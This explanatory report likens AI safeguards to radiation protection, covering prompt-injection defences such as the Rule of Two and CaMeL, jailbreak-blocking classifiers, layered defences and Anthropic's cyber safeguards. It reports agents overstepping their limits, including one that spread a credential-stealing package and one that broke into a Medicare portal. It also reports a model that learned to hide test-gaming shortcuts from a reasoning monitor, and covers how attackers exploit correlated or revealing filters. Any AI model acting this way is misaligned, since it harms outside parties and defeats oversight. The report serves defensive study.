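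An extra link between a model and outside systems can even increase the risk. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. The model had no prior information about the company. The registry added a link between them, but it also made the package available for the company's scanner to download.

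Physical distance hardly protects a system from an AI agent. Canberra is about 12,000 kilometres from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. At that distance, radiation from a small source would be more than 100 trillion times weaker than at one metre, even with nothing in between, but the distance did not protect the Medicare portal. A computer on the desk beside the machine running the agent would have been safer if it were disconnected from any network, because a person would have to carry something between the two or connect a cable before the agent could reach it.

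The number of systems within reach is a better measure of exposure than the number of links. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one website in a thousand has a flaw that the agent can find and exploit. If the agent can reach n sites and tries them all, the chance that it gets into at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The risk is about 1 per cent for ten sites and more than 99.9 per cent for the 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned. While the numbers are small, halving the list of allowed sites roughly halves the risk, a rule that a safety officer could use. This rule assumes that weak sites are scattered at random. An agent looking for medical data will go to medical sites, and a short list of those may include the only weak one.

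### Those who could not step back

A radiation technician who sees a high meter reading can leave the room. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had no such warning and did not know anyone was testing a model that could access their systems. They had never agreed to take part and gained nothing from the tests. They also could not protect themselves with distance, because a public statistics portal and an anonymous tip form are useful only if strangers can reach them.

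The operators of outside systems can still partly protect themselves. Services Australia repaired its server after the warning, and a website can limit how many requests it accepts from one visitor. But a tip form that blocked all unidentified visitors would also block the witnesses it was made for. Only the developer could have added distance easily, by giving the agent no live connection or no ability to submit forms.

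Radiation law sets a much stricter limit for bystanders than for workers and makes the licence holder responsible for keeping to it. Nobody can write such a limit for an agent's contacts with outside systems without a unit to count. Requests are a poor unit, since a million ordinary page loads may do no harm while a single form can send detectives after a false lead. Until someone finds a better unit, prompt notice matters more, because an organisation that hears of a flaw within a day, rather than after 83 days as Services Australia did, can close it before somebody else uses it.

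## Designs that keep untrusted text away from private data and actions

Testers can take an agent off the live internet, but an assistant that answers email has to read whatever strangers send it. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An email assistant usually has all three. In Willison's example, a message tells the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to the attacker and delete them.

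Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, attributes the problem to language models receiving the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text, in which they can't reliably tell whose instructions count. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95 per cent of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. When researchers report a working attack on a product, the vendor usually blocks the route the data took out. That doesn't protect people who connect their own tools, because they can easily add a new route by accident. Even a tool that only loads images can send stolen data to the site that hosts them.

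This kind of theft requires all three abilities, so removing any one of them prevents it.

### The Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned this observation into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that within one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

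The last property is broader than Willison's, since an agent that deletes files has it even if no data leaves. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot:

| Property removed | What Email-Bot may still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read and answer mail from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's mail |
| Private data | Work in a test environment without the real inbox | Nearly everything |
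| Free action | Write to trusted recipients, or to others once a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to new people |

When a job needs all three properties at once, Meta says the agent must not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". An agent can also change its properties partway through a job. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An instruction it picked up while browsing may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send the data out.

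The rule mainly protects the agent's user. An agent that browses the web and submits forms complies with the rule if it holds no private data, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal may well have complied. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

### CaMeL, step by step

Under the Rule of Two, one untrusted message is enough to restrict the whole agent. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", draws the line inside the agent instead. Debenedetti and colleagues presented the design, from Google DeepMind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops a 2023 idea of Willison's, to use two language models and let only one of them read untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

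- The planner is a model that sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
- The reader is a model that extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program, calls the tools and checks each call against fixed rules.

Suppose a user writes, "Read Dana's latest email and send her the file she asks for." From that sentence alone, the planner might write:

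```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Dana")
name  = ask_reader("Which file does this ask for?", email)
file  = find_file(name)
send_email(to="Dana", attachment=file)
```

The interpreter fetches the email and attaches two tags to it, one recording where it came from and the other who may read it. The reader sees the email and returns a file name, which keeps the email's tags because it came from the email. Next the interpreter finds the file, whose own tag lists the people the user has shared it with. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule. A typical one lets private data go only to people who are already allowed to read it.

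Suppose an attacker has inserted a line into Dana's email telling the assistant to forward the salary file to an outside address. The planner never receives this line. Its program contains a single send command, addressed to Dana, and nothing in the email can add another. The line could still cause the reader to return "salaries" as the file name. The interpreter would then find the salary file, check whether Dana is permitted to read it, and block the send because she isn't. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise describes CaMeL as blocking attacks that alter a recipient's address or a file name.

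The same rule also blocks legitimate requests. If Dana asks for a draft that the user wants to send her but has not yet shared, the interpreter cannot distinguish sending it from the theft.

### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack cases (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 2026). Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended one, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The agent with CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output, according to a summary of the results by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection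 in LLM Agents*, 2026). It is also slow, because it has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and consult the reader along the way (*ToolFence*, 2026).

Later tests found a much larger loss of usefulness. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with CaMeL's rules on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a competing design and compares it with an adapted version of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo set.

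| Test | Tasks solved in the comparison run | Tasks solved with CaMeL and its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original results | 84% (no defence) | 77% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 67–71% (CaMeL with rules off) | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version | 61% (SecureClaw) | 30% |

Researchers with a rival design ran both later tests, and 16 banking tasks are too few for a precise figure. But both models solved far fewer banking tasks with CaMeL's rules on than with them off, so the rules probably caused the loss. In both tests, CaMeL with its rules on stopped every attack in the runs that finished.

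Garby and colleagues also looked at which part of CaMeL stops the attacks. In about two thirds of their task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool that the planner had no reason to use. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no command to send money, and hidden text cannot add one. In the remaining third, the program already contained what the attacker needed, but only 3 of 282 attacks succeeded even with the rules off. On this benchmark, most of the protection came from keeping the planner away from untrusted text, while the rules accounted for a large part of the lost usefulness.

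However, the attacks were all written in advance, and none was adapted to CaMeL. Adaptive attackers have beaten other defences that looked strong on such tests, so Narisetty and colleagues tried an adapted attack on Progent, which also puts fixed rules outside the model. Progent cut the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. This is mildly encouraging for CaMeL too, but it was one hand-written attack on one small model.

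AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming too weak to show what CaMeL adds, so the case for using it with the newest models depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted the benchmark for groups of cooperating agents. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never in 949 tries against GPT-5.5.

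### A guarantee that distance cannot give

CaMeL can eliminate one risk, whereas moving away from a caesium source only reduces the dose. If the interpreter works as intended, text in an email cannot add a new action to the planner's program, however many times an attacker tries. Practice doesn't help either, although it made Gray Swan's attacker much more successful against Opus 5.

However, the guarantee covers only a defined class of attacks. Distance weakens every kind of radiation from a small source, including kinds nobody has thought to measure, but CaMeL's separation does not help when the planner misunderstands the user, and it relies on the rules to guard against a corrupted file name.

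Small errors can also have larger effects here than in radiation protection. A technician who stands 5 per cent closer to a source than planned receives about 11 per cent more radiation, which rarely matters, but a small mistake in a rule can let the same attack through every time.

A closer counterpart to CaMeL is the hot cell, a shielded chamber where workers handle strong radioactive sources with mechanical arms while watching through a thick window. Unlike those workers, CaMeL's planner can't see the untrusted text it is handling, so it has to write out every step before the work begins.

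### Tasks that need contact

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failures on ordinary tasks came from this early commitment. When an agent learns only from a tool's output that it needs another step, an ordinary agent adds the step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that its planner foresaw. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with no rules switched on, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners seem to foresee more, so this part of the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

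Agents that operate a computer through its screen require even more planning in advance, because the planner can't predict which windows or pop-ups will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives for each situation it could predict. The average program grew to 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The resulting agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and about 28 per cent on first attempts. They used 1.88 times as many tokens (units of text) as an undefended agent, a fairly modest increase.

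Attackers can also exploit the program's branches. If the planner includes a step to close any cookie notice that appears, an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click on it. The disguise gives the reader false information, which leads the program down a branch it already had, so the attacker doesn't need to add a new action. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking the reader against the page's underlying code and against a second model, but both checks could be fooled. CaMeL's rules help little here, because the same click command may close a notice or open a malicious site.

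Separation fails when a user tells the agent to read a file and do what it says. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, which solved 75 per cent of the banking tasks with its best-performing models and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks came from the same pairing of user task and attack, in which the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's planner can mark certain outside data as trusted in advance, and this let the attack through. Without that option the attack failed, but so did some honest tasks, and one model's score fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 runs. Debenedetti and colleagues had already encountered the same case and said that CaMeL is not meant to stop it.

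In Microsoft's FIDES, a related design, the planner can either leave untrusted text unread and remain as free to act as before, or read the text and work under tighter limits on everything it does afterwards. This resembles the switch that Meta allows partway through a session.

### Faulty rules and wrong labels

Somebody has to write the rules, and some obvious ones work badly. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 variants of attacks on four sets of rules:

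| Rules | Attack variants admitted, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on what the agent passes to each tool | 18 |
| Hardened versions of those checks | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus limits on where confidential data may go | 1 |

A simple check might accept any web address that ends in the company's name, including an impostor's. Simple and hardened checks did equally well against attackers who did not try such variations, so a company that tested only with ordinary attacks could not have told the two kinds of check apart.

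Rules are hardest to write for tools that can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style check barely changed how often attacks succeeded against a coding agent that types free-form commands into a computer. The paper limits this finding to its simplified version of the check, which did not include the separate reader.

Even good rules can fail if text is labelled incorrectly. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text pasted from a malicious web page. Agents that pass work to each other can make the same mistake. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent collected untrusted text and included it in its instructions to a second agent, whose planner treated it as a request from its user. Similarly, a worker who never enters a contaminated room can still be exposed to dust on a colleague's boots. The researchers' solution is to pass untrusted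 text through a separate channel that the second planner can't see. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the separate channel.

The software that tracks the labels can miss leaks too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't track information revealed when a program skips a step. Suppose a program starts with a note saying "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the note, so the note keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and used computer-checked proofs to rule out such leaks.

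Another weakness is that CaMeL applies its rules as the program runs, so it may block the last step after an hour's work. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before any tool runs. In one of their examples, a security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the program leaves out the approval, the check detects the omission and prompts the planner to correct it.

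### When people approve everything

Companies can recover some of the lost usefulness by asking the user whenever a rule blocks an action. The user could then confirm that Dana may have the draft. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that, with such approvals, designs like CaMeL do better than the usual comparison suggests. These designs complete up to 30 per cent fewer AgentDojo tasks, but only when nobody is available to approve actions. Many agents on the market already ask permission for every action with serious consequences.

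Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, counted the approvals that different agents needed on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES, which asks only when an action breaks a rule, needed about 19 and completed about as many tasks. With no approvals at all, the ordinary agent completed 24 per cent of tasks and FIDES 50 per cent. A new version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules reached 59 per cent.

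The new version can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a malicious eleventh item has approved that as well. The experiments assumed that users always notice malicious items.

Anthropic relies on software for more of this checking. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, in 2026 it made auto mode the default for several paid plans of its coding tool Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions. A classifier does not get tired as people do, but it can be fooled, so it does not offer CaMeL's guarantee.

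Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent under an attacker's complete control, with a human reviewer as the only safeguard. By asking repeatedly, the agent got a severe action approved in every case when the simulated reviewer tired, and in 93 per cent of cases when the reviewer never tired. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated injection attempts. A reviewer who wrongly approves one bad request in ten has a 90 per cent chance of approving at least one out of 22.

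A limit on attempts is easier to enforce here than against injected text because every request must pass through the same approval system. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest automatically refusing all requests once an agent has made a certain number. With a limit of three, the same reviewer would approve a bad request 27 per cent of the time. That is still a poor defence on its own. In the simulation, human review worked much better when strict rules had already blocked the most harmful actions.

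## Classifiers that block harmful requests and outputs

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon, but attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get around this training. To catch these, a developer can put a classifier between the model and its users that checks inputs and outputs and blocks any it classifies as harmful. The source is again an attacker working through the model, but here the exposed party is the public. Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's tools doesn't stop this attacker, because the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

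### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic has published the most detail about this kind of barrier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes naming common medicines and explaining school chemistry.

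A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests and answers covering both lists. The researchers used software to translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the subject and not just the wording. They trained two language models on the results, an input classifier that reads the user's request and an output classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and train the classifiers again.

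The study's best-known figures come from two different systems. One was a prototype that Anthropic asked people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

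Sharma and colleagues later built a version that needed less computing, covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of allowed subjects. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the study showed that a classifier could withstand long attack and that a classifier could be practical, but not that the same system could do both.

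The harm from leaked answers is more like a radiation burn, which requires a threshold dose, than like cancer, whose risk is usually assumed to grow in proportion to dose. A weapon takes many steps, and Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker needs a detailed answer for each one and has a 60 per cent chance of getting it. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 per cent. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The second assumption is doubtful, because the testers got past the barrier on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four. An attacker who already knows most of the process may also need only one answer.

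### Constitutional Classifiers++

People got past the older pair of classifiers because a harmful request and its answer can each look harmless when read separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, therefore replaces the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

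The team reduced the extra computation by no longer giving every conversation the same scrutiny. In the final system, a linear probe checks all traffic. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of the total, to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refuses about 500 exchanges in a million.

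| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, input and output | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest gain is that it uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. The evidence that it resists jailbreaks better is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious jailbreak, which worked on some but not all of the eight target questions. At the older pair's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

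Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study. Most of that improvement did not come from the new design, because their rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers refused only 0.073 per cent. The final system refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier did.

### What thickness would mean

A lead shield has a single thickness, which can be measured in half-value layers, but several of a classifier's settings might count as its thickness. The most obvious is its threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks, but also more harmless requests that look suspicious.

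Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of attacks follow an equally wide one centred on 4, where one unit is a standard deviation:

| Threshold | Attacks that pass | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.5 adds about 4,000 refusals per million harmless requests for each halving of the attacks that pass. Between 2 and 1, it adds about 33,000 per halving. Each half-value layer of lead on a flat wall costs roughly the same, but here each successive halving adds more refusals than the last.

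Attacks are also rare. If ten requests in a million are attacks, a threshold of 2.5 stops about nine of them and blocks some 6,200 harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore set a limit on refusals first, such as an extra 0.5 per cent on ordinary multi-turn conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within that limit. Similarly, a hospital might decide how heavy an apron its staff can wear and then buy as much lead as that weight allows.

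The owner of a lead wall bears the expense and loses the floor space, whereas much of the burden of a strict classifier falls on users who have done nothing wrong, and it falls unevenly. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their classifiers did. A company that wants a safety margin, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, has to block some requests it would be happy to answer.

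Enlarging a classifier is more like thickening a lead shield. When Sharma and colleagues held the false positive rate fixed, larger classifiers and more training data generally caught more attacks. The company spends more on computing, but users have no more harmless content blocked. Nobody has established how much larger a classifier must be to halve the number of attacks that get through, or whether each further halving takes the same increase in size.

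### Adding a second layer

Developers can also put one barrier behind another, an approach called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, calls this a core principle of risk management and notes that developers increasingly combine models trained for safety with input filters, output filters and other monitors. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared the approach to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infection substantially even though none fully prevents it.

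Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. In Sharma's study, a random sample of the testers' prompts succeeded about 14 per cent of the time against a model that had only its safety training. An input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent. In radiation terms, the input classifier was equivalent to about 2.8 half-value layers and the output classifier to another 2. An attacker facing no classifiers would do better than this sample suggests. Many testers had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, and even a model with no safety training answered the prompts in sufficient detail only 16 per cent of the time.

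If two barriers each pass 10 per cent of attacks and fail independently, they pass 1 per cent together. If they tend to fail on the same attacks, more gets through. For two barriers that each pass a share p, the share that passes both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For p = 0.1:

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that pass both barriers |
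|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the two barriers' failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the second barrier lets through 55 per cent of the attacks that the first one missed. It is then worth less than one half-value layer, compared with 3.3 on its own. The gap between correlated and independent failures widens as more layers are added. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails in different cases from the others can deserve more research than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases.

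### How correlated the layers are

For a long time, developers stacked barriers without measuring how correlated they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Two studies from the second half of 2026 have tried to measure what a layer adds.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested barriers that check an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before they take effect. The test included 560 actions that the barriers should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of these actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Pairing one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed rules, which search the text of an action for known patterns,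 worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, but the rules and the judge both missed only 1.3 per cent, about as few as independence predicts.

A barrier's score when tested alone poorly predicted how much it would add to other barriers. Behind a panel of three judges, the rules caught between one and a half and four times as many of the remaining harmful actions as a fourth judge did, depending on whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it. An expanded set of rules missed a fifth fewer harmful actions than the original set when tested alone, but caught exactly the same ones behind the panels. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86 per cent of harmful actions, caught a few that the panels missed.

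Fixed rules catch only what somebody thought to write down. On a separate collection of actions in fields the rules did not target, such as cloud services and databases, they missed 53 per cent.

Similar training is one likely reason AI judges fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with the same training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI models learn from much the same text, and developers often build several classifiers from one family of models and one set of examples. An attack phrased unlike anything in those examples may be unfamiliar to all the classifiers.

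The other possibility is that some attacks are hard for any judge to recognise. In Yang's data, this explains between 32 and 62 per cent of the overlap, depending on the method of calculation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports the same difficulty with seven safeguards around a small open model. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but two runs of one attack on the model without safeguards also succeeded on largely the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that correlation. The distinction matters to an engineer because a differently trained classifier would help with shared blind spots but might do little about requests that are hard for any judge to recognise.

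Cunningham and colleagues paired their classifier with a probe trained on the same examples. The probe reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

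Adding safeguards can also add wrongful refusals, a problem that layers of radiation shielding don't have. If either of two safeguards can refuse a request, and each wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless ones, together they refuse up to 2 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate tests that their seven safeguards would together refuse 60 per cent of harmless test requests, but the combined system refused 83 per cent. Some of their safeguards alter the text before the next one receives it, which may be why the prediction was too low.

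Anthropic's final system avoids much of this by refusing only after both stages have looked. The price is that an attack the probe doesn't flag never reaches the larger classifier. With two independent barriers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless requests, the choice looks like this:

| Rule for refusing | Attacks that pass | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
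| Either barrier flags the request | 1% | 2% |
| Both barriers flag the request | 19% | 0.01% |

Cunningham's team softened the trade-off by making the first stage very easy to trigger, so that it would miss little.

### Attackers who look for the gap

Correlation between barriers matters more when an attacker is searching for a way through. If 5.5 per cent of gamma rays pass a wall, the technician behind it receives 5.5 per cent of the dose. But an attacker needs only one success and can choose what to try. With twenty different attacks picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent against two independent barriers and 68 per cent when their correlation, ρ, is 0.5.

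Attackers can do better than random guessing if they learn from refusals. Against two independent barriers that each pass one attempt in ten, random guessing takes 100 attempts on average. If the system reveals which barrier refused, an attacker can work on them one at a time and at best needs only about 20 attempts, ten for each barrier. Refusals should therefore look the same whichever barrier they come from.

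A barrier's measured strength also depends on who is attacking it. The strongest of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards, a classifier, reduced the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 74 per cent to 3 per cent. It let through 19 per cent of another kind, although that attack used only a thirtieth of the computation. The researchers tested a small 2023 model that they chose because it is easy to break, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. Yang's study did not test an attacker who adapted to the barriers, and Yang warns that the near-independence of rules and judges does not protect against someone who targets the cases both miss.

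The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports layered safeguards but finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The 2025 edition had explained that layering is unlikely to be enough on its own because engineers developed it to prevent accidents. In an accident, gaps in the layers line up by chance, but an attacker tries to line them up.

### A penalty that hid what it punished

A classifier that only blocks text leaves the model behind it unchanged. If a developer also uses a detector's verdicts to reward or penalise a model during training, the model may learn to avoid detection. The safeguard can then create a new hazard, much as lead gives off X-rays when it stops fast electrons. Google has reported an effect of this kind in AI training.

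*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google made this mistake by accident. The company penalised the model for taking shortcuts, such as getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. The penalty was supposed to apply only to what the model did, but it also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Open discussion of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

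*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further results from the safety report Google published with the model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent over the same training. If the number of shortcuts grew by that much, the undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled. Models can discover more shortcuts as training goes on, so the penalty need not have caused the increase. But it probably did cause the model to disclose shortcuts less often, because the disclosure rate stayed about the same in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Google studied one small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect may be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

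When a badly chosen radiation shield produces X-rays, a meter can still detect them. In Google's run, however, the model kept taking shortcuts but talked about them less, so anyone who judged the penalty by how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that it was working. Google's remedy is to exclude the written reasoning from its penalties so that a monitor reading it can still find evidence of shortcuts.

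## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two kinds of protection

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with the strictest safeguards the company had used. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but no classifiers against hacking, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. In radiation terms, Fable 5 relied on shielding, while Mythos 5 relied on distance because most people had no access to it.

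The source here is an attacker who uses the model to break into computers, and the exposed party is anyone who depends on vulnerable software.

### A fallback to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback. The refusal includes the category that triggered it, which helps honest developers but also gives attackers a hint about which classifier to try to get past.

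A lead wall weakens the beam, whereas the fallback swaps the source for a weaker one. How much weaker depends on the task. Anthropic compared the two models without Fable 5's safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10-fold |
| Average progress towards an exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine, out of 16 steps | 10.75 | 5.56 | 1.9-fold |
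| Gaining at least some control over memory in open-source programs | 32.4% | 18.2% | 1.8-fold |
| Reproducing a vulnerability from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 1.07-fold |

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. Switching to Opus 4.8 provides 3.3 half-value layers of shielding on the Firefox task, but only 0.1 on reproducing a described vulnerability. The fallback mainly removes the exploit-writing skill that set the new model apart.

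The classifiers also need time to recognise an attack. On the Chrome test they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. An attacker keeps whatever the model has produced by then. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives hackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, which suggests that the early turns yield little.

### The safety margin

Many requests about hacking are useful to attackers and defenders alike. In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts them into four groups:

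| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers did in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network as a hired tester | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can also find | Block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

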